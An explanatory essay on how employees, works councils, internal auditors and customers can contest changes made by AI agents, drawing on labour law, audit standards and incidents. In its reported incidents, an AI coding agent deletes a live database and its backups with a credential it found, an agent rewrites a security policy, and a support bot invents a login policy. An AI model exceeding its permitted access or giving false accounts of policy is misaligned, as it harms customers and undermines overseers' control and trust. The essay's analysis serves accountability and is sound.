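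*Katz* allows an employer to continue an established practice, and companies that use agents could use this as a defence. If an agent has rerouted work every week for two years, the company could argue that weekly rerouting is the practice and that no single adjustment changes anything. But the Court counted the merit raises as a change, even though the employer had given raises before, because the employer had so much discretion over who got one. The same reasoning may apply to an agent that pursues a goal such as faster repairs, since it also has wide discretion, unlike a payroll program that applies a fixed formula.

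Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, but the rest can still challenge some workplace rules without first breaking them. Anyone may file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, even someone the rule does not bind, which is one of the few examples of open standing in labour law. Under *Stericycle* (2023), a rule is presumptively unlawful if an employee who depends on the job could reasonably read it as restricting the right to organize. The employer can defend the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate and substantial interest that a narrower rule would not. A phone ban that stops staff from photographing unsafe conditions might fail this test, but a rule would not fail just because it is pointless.

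*Stericycle* was still the Board's test at the start of 2026. A Republican majority had just taken over, and many labour lawyers expected it to return to a test that favours employers. But that majority had only two members, and by custom the Board needs three votes to overrule a precedent.

Unions can also negotiate their own rules into a contract. The contract for Politico's journalists requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI that would materially affect their work. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract's AI provisions with two products, one that published live summaries of political events and one that generated reports for subscribers. Le Trehondat (2026), in *États-Unis : IA sous contrôle syndical*, reports that oil refinery workers bargained this year to stop employers from using AI to track their movements,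 rate their productivity and discipline them automatically. Such a ban would apply whenever an agent tried to do one of these things. A notice clause like Politico's is easier to apply when management introduces a tool than when the tool later changes something.

### Whether later changes count afresh

Most of the rights described so far have the same weakness, because they arise when an employer introduces a tool or changes working conditions, while an agent keeps making changes long after it is introduced. None of the French or German cases involved a change that an agent made by itself, so it is unclear whether each such change would require a new consultation.

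The 2026 Nanterre order is good authority that a change in how an employer uses software can require a new consultation. The judge found that the software did much the same as before, but ordered a consultation because it would cover more people and feed into their reviews. Suppose CS Group had installed an agent years earlier, with the council's approval, to keep CVs up to date. By the judge's reasoning, the company would have to consult the council again before the agent started using the same data to assign people to projects. French case law also requires an employer running a complex project in stages to consult the council before each decision. The labour code requires employers to inform the council before "any modification" to automated personnel management, although a duty to inform is weaker than a duty to consult.

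An employer could read the Nanterre order the other way. CS Group's managers had chosen two new products and presented them at a meeting, so there was a decision for the council to discuss. Under the case law that the Paris judge cited in the France Télévisions case, the duty to consult arises when a management body forms an intention definite enough to affect how the company runs. When an agent moves three callers from one queue to another, no management body has formed any intention. The Raiponse ruling also helps the employer, because the council had no right to be consulted again on improvements to a chatbot it had already considered. Consulting on every adjustment would also be unmanageable, because if a consultation takes a month and an agent makes forty adjustments a month, about forty consultations would be open at any time.

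The point about intention goes too far, because it would let an employer avoid consulting anyone by giving the decision to an agent. The employer did decide to let the agent choose, and it can consult the council on how much the agent may decide. For the changes the agent then makes, a sensible test is whether the employer would have had to consult the council if a manager had made the same change. A manager wouldn't consult the council about moving three callers, but should expect to consult it about giving half of all night shifts to ten engineers.

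That test must also account for changes that are small individually but large together. CMS's *Intelligence artificielle : le forçage de la consultation du CSE*, which is critical of the courts, argues that an existing system needs a new consultation only after a substantial modification. The idea comes from the EU's Platform Work Directive, which requires platforms to consult workers' representatives on substantial changes in how they use automated systems. The threshold is reasonable if the employer measures the total effect of changes since the last consultation. If the employer assesses each adjustment separately, the changes affecting the team with the difficult callers will never reach the threshold.

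Events at Infopro after the Créteil ruling show how far a tool's role can shift. The councils gave unfavourable opinions in late 2025, and management switched the tools back on. SNJ-CGT reports that management also refused regular consultations as the rollout continued. In May 2026 it announced that it would cut all 19 copy-editing posts and create five new ones that would require working with AI across 26 titles. In *Infopro Digital : comment licencier économiquement avec 27% de marge* (2026), SNJ-CGT complains that a tool employees could once ignore had become compulsory. The representatives also noticed that the company, which had denied that AI was a new technology, was now citing technological change to justify the cuts.

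Infopro's new system corrects spelling, proposes a rewrite and highlights facts for someone to check. *Médias : la bataille des salariés d'Infopro contre l'agent IA de la direction* (Monnier, 2026) calls it an AI agent. A union delegate who saw a demonstration said the rewrite had made the article longer (Bouvines, 2026, *A Infopro, l’IA serait génératrice de chômage*). In September the court in Créteil suspended the reorganization and eight of the dismissals. The works council had argued that the company never simulated real use of the new functions, although it admitted that people would have to check the output (Paquette, 2026, *LSA, l’Usine Nouvelle… la justice retoque le remplacement des journalistes par l’IA*). The judge ordered tests under real conditions, including trial issues of the magazines, and set a penalty of €8,000 a day.

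The council won this second case by pointing to overwork and other risks to health, and did not need to show that the technology was new. French councils can therefore contest a later change through their other rights, if its effects are serious enough. But Infopro's management had announced its plan and had to consult on it. If the agent had gradually taken over the copy editors' work without an announcement, the council might have had nothing definite to challenge in court.

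### Agreeing in advance

An employer and a council can avoid much of this argument with a framework agreement that defines which changes need consultation. Syndex's *Webinaire IA* (2025), training material from a consultancy that works for employee representatives, suggests a standing committee on AI, set up by company agreement. The committee would meet at least three times a year, help prepare consultations and bring in in-house specialists. Some recent French agreements also require the employer to inform the council before a test begins, as CMS notes, which makes the council less likely to demand a full consultation during the test.

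For an agent, such an agreement could sort changes by their effect on staff:

| Change by an installed agent | What the agreement could require |
|---|---|
| It corrects a spelling mistake in a policy | An entry in a log that the council can read |
| It moves work between people or teams, within agreed limits | A monthly summary of the total effect on each team |
| It would take a person or team past a limit, in one step or in many | Consultation before the change takes effect |
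| It would use data for a new purpose, such as performance reviews, or cover a new group of staff | Consultation before the change takes effect, however small the edit |

In the on-call example, the agreement might let the agent add up to two nights a year to any engineer's share. The rewrite that gave ten engineers nine extra nights each would have needed a consultation. The company would have to count added nights from a fixed starting point, because otherwise the agent could add two every month. It should also build the limit into the agent's permissions, since instructions alone did not stop the agent at Replit.

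Categories like these can still fail if the employer alone decides where a change belongs, so the council needs a way to dispute the classification. It also needs to negotiate before the agent is in use. France's government opened talks on a framework agreement for AI in the civil service on 18 June 2026, two days after announcing that it would give several AI tools to all state employees. The CGT union's opening statement, *Déclaration liminaire* (2026), objected that the government could not roll out the tools first, negotiate afterwards and call it dialogue. A council that starts negotiating after a rollout has been announced can still negotiate limits on later changes, but it has lost much of its bargaining power over the tool itself.

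### The cost of delay

Employers' main complaint is delay. Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation* warns French companies to expect a wait of one month, or two if the council appoints an expert, and the software may change several times in that period. CMS adds that suspending a tool already in use always has drawbacks, which judges should weigh against what a consultation could still achieve. If the employer can no longer change its plans in response to the council's opinion, a suspension only punishes the employer.

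France Télévisions said it could not suspend the new version of Raiponse because the supplier had stopped maintaining the old one. It had created MedIAGen, a secure platform, after noticing that more and more staff were visiting public AI services from work computers, where they might expose company data. Suspending MedIAGen could send them back to those services. For an urgent security fix, even a week's wait could do more harm than the change itself, so a framework agreement should let the employer act first and consult afterwards, as long as it can still undo the change.

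Much of the delay in the French cases came from employers who refused to consult. The company in the first Nanterre case told its council about the applications in January 2024 and was still arguing about them in court more than a year later. If consultation had begun at once, it would normally have ended by late March, even if the council had brought in an expert.

Some procedures are also much faster. On 30 September 2026, a union at RATP, which runs the Paris metro, filed a formal warning that management had introduced AI without properly consulting the staff's elected representatives. Management then had five working days to meet the union and record the outcome in writing (ActuIA, *IA à la RATP*, 2026). That is too little time to examine a complex system, but enough to find out whether an agent's latest change needs a full consultation.

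## The powers of internal auditors

A works council can object only to a change it has heard about, and an agent's change may go unnoticed for months. Internal auditors can look for such changes without waiting for a complaint. They work inside an organization but independently of its management, and they report to its board on whether its controls (the procedures meant to prevent or catch mistakes) are effective.

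An internal auditor's standing comes from a mandate, which covers even changes that have harmed nobody. This is useful because a careless approval that did no damage this quarter may cause harm later. But an auditor usually can't stop or reverse the change. An audit normally ends in findings, and management decides how to respond.

### Mandate, independence and access

The main rulebook for internal auditors is the *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. The Standards are not law, and the IIA's *Statements of Position* acknowledges that not every organization must have an internal audit function. The New York Stock Exchange requires most companies it lists to have one. A shop with three employees, like Andon Market, is unlikely to have one.

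Under the Standards, the board approves a charter that sets out what the auditors may examine. The board also authorizes the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, who leads the auditors, and should meet that person at least once a year without management present. The board and senior management must support the auditors' unrestricted access to the records, people and property they need. If managers withhold records, narrow an audit the board has approved, or press auditors to change a finding, the chief audit executive must tell the board.

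Internal auditors have much wider access than employees or their representatives. At France Télévisions, an internal auditor with a suitable charter could have asked at any time for the MedIAGen documents that the judge refused to the works council.

Independence is harder to achieve in a small organization. If there is no board, the Standards treat whoever governs the organization as the board, and that may be its chief executive. An auditor at a start-up could therefore report to the person who deployed the agent.

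The IIA's 2020 *Three Lines Model* describes how auditors fit in with everyone else who deals with risk. The institute replaced it in July 2026 with a revised statement that keeps the same structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026). Managers and operational staff form the first line and own the risks of their daily work. Specialists in areas such as security or compliance form the second line and advise, monitor and challenge the first. Internal audit, the third line, assesses how well the other two are working. The manager who told an agent to rewrite the on-call rota belongs to the first line, and a team that sets the company's rules for agents would belong to the second.

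A company can give its second-line specialists the power to block a change, but in the revised model, as Mims summarizes it, internal auditors take on no management responsibility or decision-making authority. An auditor who could veto changes would share responsibility for every change that went ahead, and would later have to audit her own decisions. The Standards warn that people who review their own work tend to overlook mistakes in it.

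### When management accepts the risk

Suppose an auditor finds that managers are approving agents' policy edits after reading only a summary. The head of engineering replies that reading every edit would take too long, and that the company can tolerate an occasional mistake. Managers are entitled to accept some risks, and the auditor may be too cautious.

If the chief audit executive believes a risk is greater than the organization has said it will tolerate, the IIA's Standards require her to raise it with senior management and, if that fails, with the board. The board then decides what to do. The Standards state that resolving the risk is not her responsibility. They suggest recording management's reasons and the name of the person who accepted the risk. If auditors and managers disagree about an audit's results, each side may attach a statement to the report.

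Recording who accepted a risk partly solves the problem of many hands, because at least one identifiable person has agreed to bear the consequences. Managers can't avoid this by ignoring the audit report. If they miss a deadline for fixing a problem, the chief audit executive has to decide whether the delay amounts to accepting the risk.

The people affected by the change have no part in this procedure. The report goes to those who can make sure that the organization considers its findings, usually managers and the board. The auditors do not have to tell the ten engineers with extra nights what they found. An employee can bring a concern to the auditors, but the auditors may decide that other risks matter more, so this is closer to giving feedback than to contesting a change.

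### An audit of agent-made changes

Suppose the auditors at the software company with the on-call rota decide to examine everything its agents changed in three months. They first need criteria, because an audit finding is a difference between how things are and how they should be. The company's policies are the obvious source. If it has no rule about who must approve an agent's edit to a policy, the auditors can recommend one, but they will struggle to fault the manager for an edit that lacked approval.

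The auditors then need a complete list of the changes. The agents' own logs are a poor basis for it, since the audit would miss any change an agent failed to log. The Standards treat information as more reliable when auditors obtain it directly or from an independent source. The auditors should therefore compile the list from the systems where the changes took effect, such as version control, the scheduling software and the policy library, and compare it with the logs. A change that appears in the scheduling software but not in the logs points to a gap in the records. If the agents have been working under employees' logins, the auditors may be unable to tell who made which change, which they can also report as a finding.

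Suppose the list contains 1,200 changes. The auditors take a sample and apply three tests to each change in it. The rota would do badly:

| Test | What the auditors check | The on-call rota |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Someone with authority over the policy, record or code allowed this change | Pass, if the manager is in charge of the rota policy |
| Separation of duties | The person who approved the change is not the person who requested it | Fail, because the manager did both |
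| Evidence of review | The approver examined the change itself | Fail, because she read only the agent's summary |

The authorization test has to cover more than the agent's login. Weber reports in *An AI agent rewrote a Fortune 50 security policy* that George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, described such a case at a security conference in March 2026. An agent with valid credentials had rewritten a large company's security policy. Kurtz did not name the company, and CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in such stories because it sells protection against the risk.

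To check separation of duties, the auditors can compare the names on the request and the approval. Companies that enforce approval rules for code will already have these records for code changes, but they may not have them for changes to a policy library. Deciding whether anyone reviewed a change takes more judgement. A written question about the ranking would be good evidence that someone had examined the rota, while an approval four seconds after the request would suggest that nobody had.

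When a change fails a test, the auditors look for the cause together with management, which often understands it better. For example, a manager may have approved a rota from a summary because the approval screen showed nothing else. Disciplining her would leave every other manager with the same screen. The auditors also rate how serious the problem is by how likely it is to recur and how much harm it could do.

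The auditors' report must name the people responsible for fixing each problem and give a planned date for the fix. After that date, the auditors must confirm that the fix is in place, and for a serious finding they should test it instead of taking the manager's word. In this case, they could take a new sample of policy changes and check whether approvers now see the full text.

This audit would probably miss the faulty ranking unless the auditors also looked at the alert data, so the engineers would still need their own way to request a review.

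### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditors pick 60 of the 1,200 changes at random and find a proper review behind every one. If a share *p* of all the changes lacked a proper review, the chance of this result would be roughly (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The exact chance is slightly lower because the auditors don't pick the same change twice.

| Changes without a proper review | Share of the 1,200 | Chance that a sample of 60 contains none of them |
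|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 95% |
| 12 | 1% | 54% |
| 24 | 2% | 29% |
| 60 | 5% | 4% |

A clean sample is therefore good evidence that fewer than 5% of the changes lacked a proper review, because otherwise the auditors would very probably have found at least one. It is weak evidence that the share is below 2%, and almost no evidence about any particular change. If the rota change was the only one that quarter without a proper review, the auditors had a 95% chance of missing it. To be 95% confident that the share was below 1%, they would need a clean sample of more than 260 changes.

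Random sampling also gives a corrected spelling mistake the same chance of selection as a new rota for 40 people. The auditors should examine all the changes that affect people most and sample the rest. They would have to judge the effect themselves, because an agent or its operator could describe a major change as a minor one.

Software can reduce the need for samples. The Standards encourage auditors to use tools that test every item, and a simple script could compare the names on all 1,200 requests and approvals. That would show whether duties were separated throughout the quarter and leave the auditors more time to judge the quality of the reviews.

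To find the problem affecting the team with the difficult callers, the auditors would have to compare the calls each team received at the start and end of the quarter, because checking changes one at a time would still not reveal it. The Standards list trend analysis among the methods auditors can use, but somebody has to think of applying it to workloads, and a complaint from the team would be a good reason to do so.

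### Changes to financial systems

American law is strictest about changes that could distort a company's accounts. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must give a separate opinion on those controls. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the company's reports.

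The Act does not set rules for software changes, but auditors have to consider them because most accounting now depends on software. A program that calculates revenue is reliable only if nobody can alter it without approval. Auditors therefore usually look for an approved request, evidence of testing, and separation between the person who writes a change and the person who deploys it. An agent that can both edit the revenue program and deploy the edit breaks that separation, even if all its edits so far have been correct.

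Frequent changes also make the audit more expensive. Under the rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies, an auditor who has tested an automated control once can sometimes rely on that test in later years, after confirming that the control has not changed and that the company's controls over access and program changes still work. If an agent rewrites the program every month, the auditor has to test it again.

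A flaw in these controls is a "material weakness" if it creates a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or catch a significant error in its accounts, even if no error has occurred. A company with a material weakness cannot report that its controls are effective, and it must disclose the weakness to investors. The auditor still cannot veto the agent's edit, but executives have a strong reason to fix the problem before the annual report.

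The Act also gives employees something close to open standing. The board's audit committee must have a procedure for handling complaints about accounting and the controls over it, and employees must be able to complain anonymously. A complainant does not have to show personal injury, so the finance colleague who spotted the error in the on-call ranking could use this channel if she found a similar error in the revenue program, though the committee would not have to reply to her. She could not use it for the rota, which has no significant effect on the accounts.

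### From auditing models to auditing agents

Internal audits of AI have a shorter history. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, proposed an influential procedure based on practices in aerospace, medical devices and finance. Auditors first examine a system's intended use and the harm it could cause. They then identify the people involved, collect documents about the data and the model, and test the system, including with inputs chosen to make it fail. Finally, they compare the results with the company's ethical principles and agree on a plan to reduce the risks, which may include not releasing the system.

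The paper illustrates the procedure with invented cases, so it doesn't show how well the procedure works in a real company. It also acknowledges that internal auditors share interests with the organization they audit. The procedure's main advantage is that the auditors finish before the system can affect anyone. They can test what an agent is able to change and who has to approve it. But an agent that passes the audit can still write a bad rota months later, so the changes themselves need a later audit.

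More recent guidance concentrates on that later stage. KPMG and The Institute of Internal Auditors Singapore argue in *The Agentic Opportunity* that taking samples after the event is "ill-suited" to the speed of agents. They recommend frequent monitoring built into the system. They also recommend that companies treat agents as privileged users, a category normally reserved for administrators with wide access. A named person would decide what each agent may do, and someone would review its logged actions. Auditors would check whether the company has any rules for AI before testing how accurate the AI is.

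These are sensible precautions, although KPMG sells advice on AI and benefits if companies decide they need more of it. The guide offers no evidence that continuous monitoring catches more bad changes than checking a good sample does. Monitoring compares changes with existing rules, so a routing adjustment within its permitted limits would not set off an alert.

Many auditors have yet to examine agents. The Singapore guide draws on a 2026 survey report that lists disruption from AI among the risks auditors' attention has not kept up with. The IIA's *Agentic AI* (2026), a June webinar sponsored by software vendors, was partly for auditors whose plans for the year did not include agents. Neither source shows how many audit departments have tested an agent's changes in the way described above.

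### The METR evaluators at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can have some of an internal auditor's access without depending on the organization's management for their jobs. The AI company Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see confidential information and publish their conclusions. The six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports.

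The evaluators examine the laboratory and the risks of its work. They do not hear objections to particular changes, and they have no more power than an internal auditor to reverse one. The main difference is that METR publishes its conclusions, whereas an internal auditor can show the board all the evidence but the public normally sees none of it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an auditor may have to withhold evidence when it publishes. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table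 of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

A review published two weeks earlier had weaker formal terms. Anthropic could veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing. The three reviewers, also from METR, had worked only from Anthropic's own risk report. The later team had seen much more of the company, so Anthropic probably had more to remove. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a review's independence.

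The redactions make it harder for outsiders to check the conclusions. The IIA expects auditors to document their work thoroughly enough that another competent auditor could repeat it and reach the same result. Someone with full access could perhaps repeat METR's assessment, but an ordinary reader has to trust METR's judgement.

Companies could adopt a similar arrangement for internal audits that affect staff. The auditors would give the board the full report and give the works council, or the employees affected, a version without personal data and security details. Management could ask for redactions but not block the report, and the auditors would state whether any missing evidence was important to their findings. The ten engineers would then at least learn that nobody had properly reviewed their rota.

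### Late audits, prior advice and audit agents

Audits often come too late to help the people a change has harmed. If the auditors examine the rota after three months, the ten fastest engineers will have worked about 22 extra nights between them. An agent may also have replaced a rule several times before anyone audits the first version. Continuous monitoring would shorten the delay, but auditors who ran a system that blocked bad changes would be doing management's job. It makes more sense for a second-line team to run the monitoring and for auditors to test whether it works.

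The Singapore guide's other remedy is to involve auditors while a company is still designing its system. That could have prevented the problem with the rota, since an auditor would probably have objected to an approval screen that showed only a summary. But if the auditor had accepted the screen, she would later have had to report that her own advice was wrong.

The IIA's Standards allow auditors to advise on an activity and audit it later, as long as the chief audit executive confirms that the advice does not impair their objectivity and assigns staff accordingly. But the Standards presume that auditors lack objectivity if they audit an activity they were responsible for within the previous 12 months. A large department can have one auditor advise and another do the audit, but a department of two will find this difficult and should probably hire an outsider to audit any agent whose controls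 it helped to design.

Audit teams are also starting to use agents. *Internal Audit in the Age of Generative AI* (Nashir, Valkenburg and Djairam, 2026), a guide for the Dutch branches of two professional bodies, describes five levels of adoption, from writing good prompts to using agents as autonomous audit assistants, although it does not treat the last level as a goal in itself. One benefit it describes is that AI can examine all of an organization's data instead of a sample. Valkenburg founded the company AuditAgent.ai, so he has an interest in how quickly auditors adopt such tools.

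An audit agent that read all 1,200 changes would remove the sampling error calculated above, but it could still misjudge the changes. It might accept a fluent but empty approval comment as evidence of review. If it ran on the same model as the agent that made the changes, it might also share that agent's blind spots and be convinced by the same faulty on-call ranking. Nashir and colleagues recommend testing and monitoring any AI used in an audit. They also warn against cutting audit budgets before AI has delivered the expected savings.

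Auditors can measure part of this problem by giving the audit agent records that contain known errors, a method the Singapore guide suggests for testing AI tools in general. They might put 20 improperly approved changes into a copy of the quarter's records and count how many the agent finds. If it finds only 12, a clean result on the real records is much weaker evidence than it seems. The test covers only the kinds of error the auditors thought to include, so a person should still read some of the changes the agent passed, starting with those that affect the most people.

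## Customers and others outside the organization

Customers usually learn of an agent's change from its results, such as a refused refund or a page that won't load. They can't comment on a pull request or read an internal audit report. Their claim to a review depends largely on how the change affected them.

Some of an agent's changes apply to a particular customer, such as closing an account. Others alter the terms of a service for everyone who uses it, such as the number of days people have to return a purchase. Many more are internal and harm customers only if something fails, as when a faulty edit takes a website offline.

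Customers have the best case for a review when the company has made a decision about them individually, because complaints procedures exist to correct such decisions. A change of terms is more like the phone rule at Andon Market because it applies to everyone, although most customers can change shops more easily than employees can change jobs. After a failure, customers mainly want a fix and compensation, and the company usually wants the fix too.

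### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that rental businesses, mainly car rental firms, use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with a login credential during a routine task in the company's test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this, it used another credential it had found, which had far more access than PocketOS realized. The deletion destroyed the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

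The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. In a post reproduced by the hosting company ETC Maryland, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says he spent that Saturday helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS had restored an older backup that lacked the last three months of data. Some newer firms no longer had an account in the database, though the payment system was still billing them.

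The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, the date given in the AI Incident Database. Crane wrote in a post that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) dates that post to Saturday 25 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date of the deletion as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

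Railway turned out to have separate disaster backups of the data. Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had restored everything within 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also describes the recovery as apparently complete. The recovery came too late to help anyone who had gone without a car on Saturday.

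| Affected party | Could complain to | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A person who had booked a car | The rental firm | The firm may owe them a car or a refund but can't find the booking |
| A rental firm | PocketOS | PocketOS blames its suppliers, and the firm has no contract with them |
| PocketOS | Railway and the maker of Cursor | Both can point to PocketOS's own choices, and suppliers' contracts commonly limit what they owe |

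Crane blamed Cursor for breaking its safety rules and Railway for allowing a single request to delete live data without confirmation. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a credential with full permissions. ETC Maryland, which sells hosting itself, thinks PocketOS should have kept better backups. All three may be right, but a renter left without a car should not have to work out each company's share of the blame before complaining.

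In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) call the uncertainty over who is liable for an agent's actions part of a "legal attribution gap". They also argue that a company cannot excuse itself by calling its agent unpredictable, because well-publicized incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions. That argument would help a rental firm more against PocketOS, which deployed the agent, than against Railway.

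A right to contest the deletion would have been of little use to the rental firms, because PocketOS wanted to reverse it as much as they did. Contesting the arrangement that left such a powerful credential within an agent's reach would have been more useful. But PocketOS had not noticed that problem either, and outsiders are seldom told how a supplier uses agents.

### Moffatt and the bereavement fare

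In November 2022, after their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for a refund within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked the flights, applied within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still did not pay the refund.

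Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's online small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, and won. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", called the argument "remarkable", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

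The decision carries little weight as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and in a mailing-list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) calls it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal, so a well-prepared company with clear terms might do better on similar facts.

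Moffatt also won because the chatbot had described a more generous rule than the real one. If an agent had abolished refunds after travel and the chatbot had reported the change correctly, a passenger who booked afterwards would not have been misled. The tribunal ordered only payment, although it can also order a party to do something or stop doing it. Air Canada had told Moffatt it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the decision did not require the update.

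### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, a year before the PocketOS deletion, users of Cursor found that the software logged them out when they switched devices. Some emailed customer support, and "Sam" replied that this was expected under a new login policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam was an AI bot and had made the policy up. Users complained on Reddit and on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and some cancelled their subscriptions.

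Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company that makes Cursor, issued a correction about three hours later, according to CX Network: "We have no such policy." Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes a report in The Register that traces the logouts to a since-fixed technical fault on slow connections. The company refunded the developer who raised the problem and began labelling support emails written by AI.

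Sam did not change Cursor's actual policy, but customers had no way to know that. A software fault looked to them like a change of terms, so an office that handled only billing disputes or only technical faults could have turned them away. A company should therefore accept complaints about a problem's effects and find the cause itself.

The protest got results far faster than Moffatt, who waited almost 15 months between applying for the refund and winning the case. However, Truell had no duty to reply, and Cursor's customers are mostly programmers who know where to complain in public. One user had less success on Cursor's own forum. In the thread *Cursor customer support is really bad?*, this user describes losing access to some AI models mid-month without notice, asking for help, and getting an AI reply and a locked thread. The company responded to the thread by calling such feedback "genuinely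 useful", but nobody was obliged to review the change.

### Effects on customers and internal workflows

A company could limit customers' standing by letting them contest what it does to them but not how it organizes its work. That would keep customers out of disputes like the one over the on-call rota, where the engineers have more at stake and usually know more. A large company may also have millions of customers, including competitors and fraudsters who would want to learn how its internal checks work.

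This limit is reasonable for staffing, but it fails when a workflow determines what customers receive. Suppose a shop's published terms allow returns within 30 days, and an agent rewrites the staff instructions to also require the original packaging. In practice, customers who threw away the packaging can no longer get a refund, even though the shop could call the change an internal matter because its terms are the same and nobody has yet been refused.

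Internal rules can also cut customers off entirely. In February 2026, Railway introduced new fraud-detection rules, and its automated system wrongly shut down legitimate customers' services. *Incident Report* (Moore and Over, 2026) puts the share affected at about 3% of Railway's fleet. Whoever wrote the rules, a customer whose database goes offline would reasonably want to challenge them as well as the shutdown.

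One can test whether a workflow change affects a customer by applying the old and new versions to her case. If she would have received a refund under the old instructions but not under the new ones, the edit caused the refusal, even if it changed only a document for staff. She should be able to dispute both the packaging requirement and whether she kept the box. An employee facing a warning needs the same right to dispute the rule behind the warning.

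This test should cover only changes to what customers are entitled to, or to what they must do to get it. Applied more broadly, it would treat almost every internal change as a decision about customers. For example, a new packing method might delay a parcel by a day, but customers should not be able to demand a review unless the company had promised a delivery date.

Companies can also fairly reply that they are free to become less generous. Customers have no permanent right to a refund policy, and those who buy after a published change can take it into account. But that reply does not work against people who bought before the change, or against anyone if the new requirement appears only in staff instructions. A review would not give even these customers a veto. The shop could show that people had been returning used goods as new, and keep the packaging rule for future sales.

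Data protection law is unlikely to fill this gap, because Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, and refusing a refund on a kettle would rarely have one.

### Contract, complaints and regulators

Contracts work fairly well for people who deal with a company directly, and the company might argue that customers therefore don't need standing. After an outage that did not involve an AI agent, the car-sharing company Zipcar refunded some bookings, offered credit for future trips and paid for some customers' alternative transport. 404 Media's *A total meltdown* quotes Zipcar as saying that its response varied by case. People who had booked through PocketOS's customers could ask their own rental firms for similar help, but that would leave small firms paying for a failure they did not cause.

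Contracts between businesses often shift much of the risk to the buyer. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) excludes liability for lost data and revenue, and caps other claims at the fees paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions such as gross negligence. It makes customers responsible for their own backups. If Railway's own defects took a service down for 30 hours in a 30-day month, availability would be 95.8%, and the customer would receive a credit worth 25% of the monthly fee. PocketOS may have had different terms, but under terms like these it could recover very little to pass on to the rental firms.

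Someone further down the chain usually has no contract to rely on. The tribunal in Moffatt found a duty of care because Air Canada was selling to a consumer, but a person renting a car has no such relationship with PocketOS. Courts in common-law countries are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss caused by a stranger's carelessness. The chain can also be longer than a renter would expect. Railway depended on Google Cloud, which took it offline on 20 May 2026 by blocking its account, according to a note added to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024).

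Complaints procedures can help people without a contract, but the company controls the outcome. Air Canada admitted its chatbot's mistake and offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. Publicity can matter more than the merits of a complaint. Crane had waited more than 30 hours for an answer about recovery when he published his post, which drew more than 6.8 million views. Index.vn's *Nine seconds of disaster* reports that Railway's support staff had overlooked the recoverable backup after misreading a ticket as resolved.

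Another Railway customer accidentally deleted data, and Railway replied that it could do nothing unless the customer had arranged backups (docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The customer pointed to the PocketOS recovery and asked for an engineer to look at the case. The two deletions were technically different, which may have justified treating them differently, but a customer who had not read about PocketOS would not have known to ask. Railway did make deletions of this kind reversible for 48 hours for everyone (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

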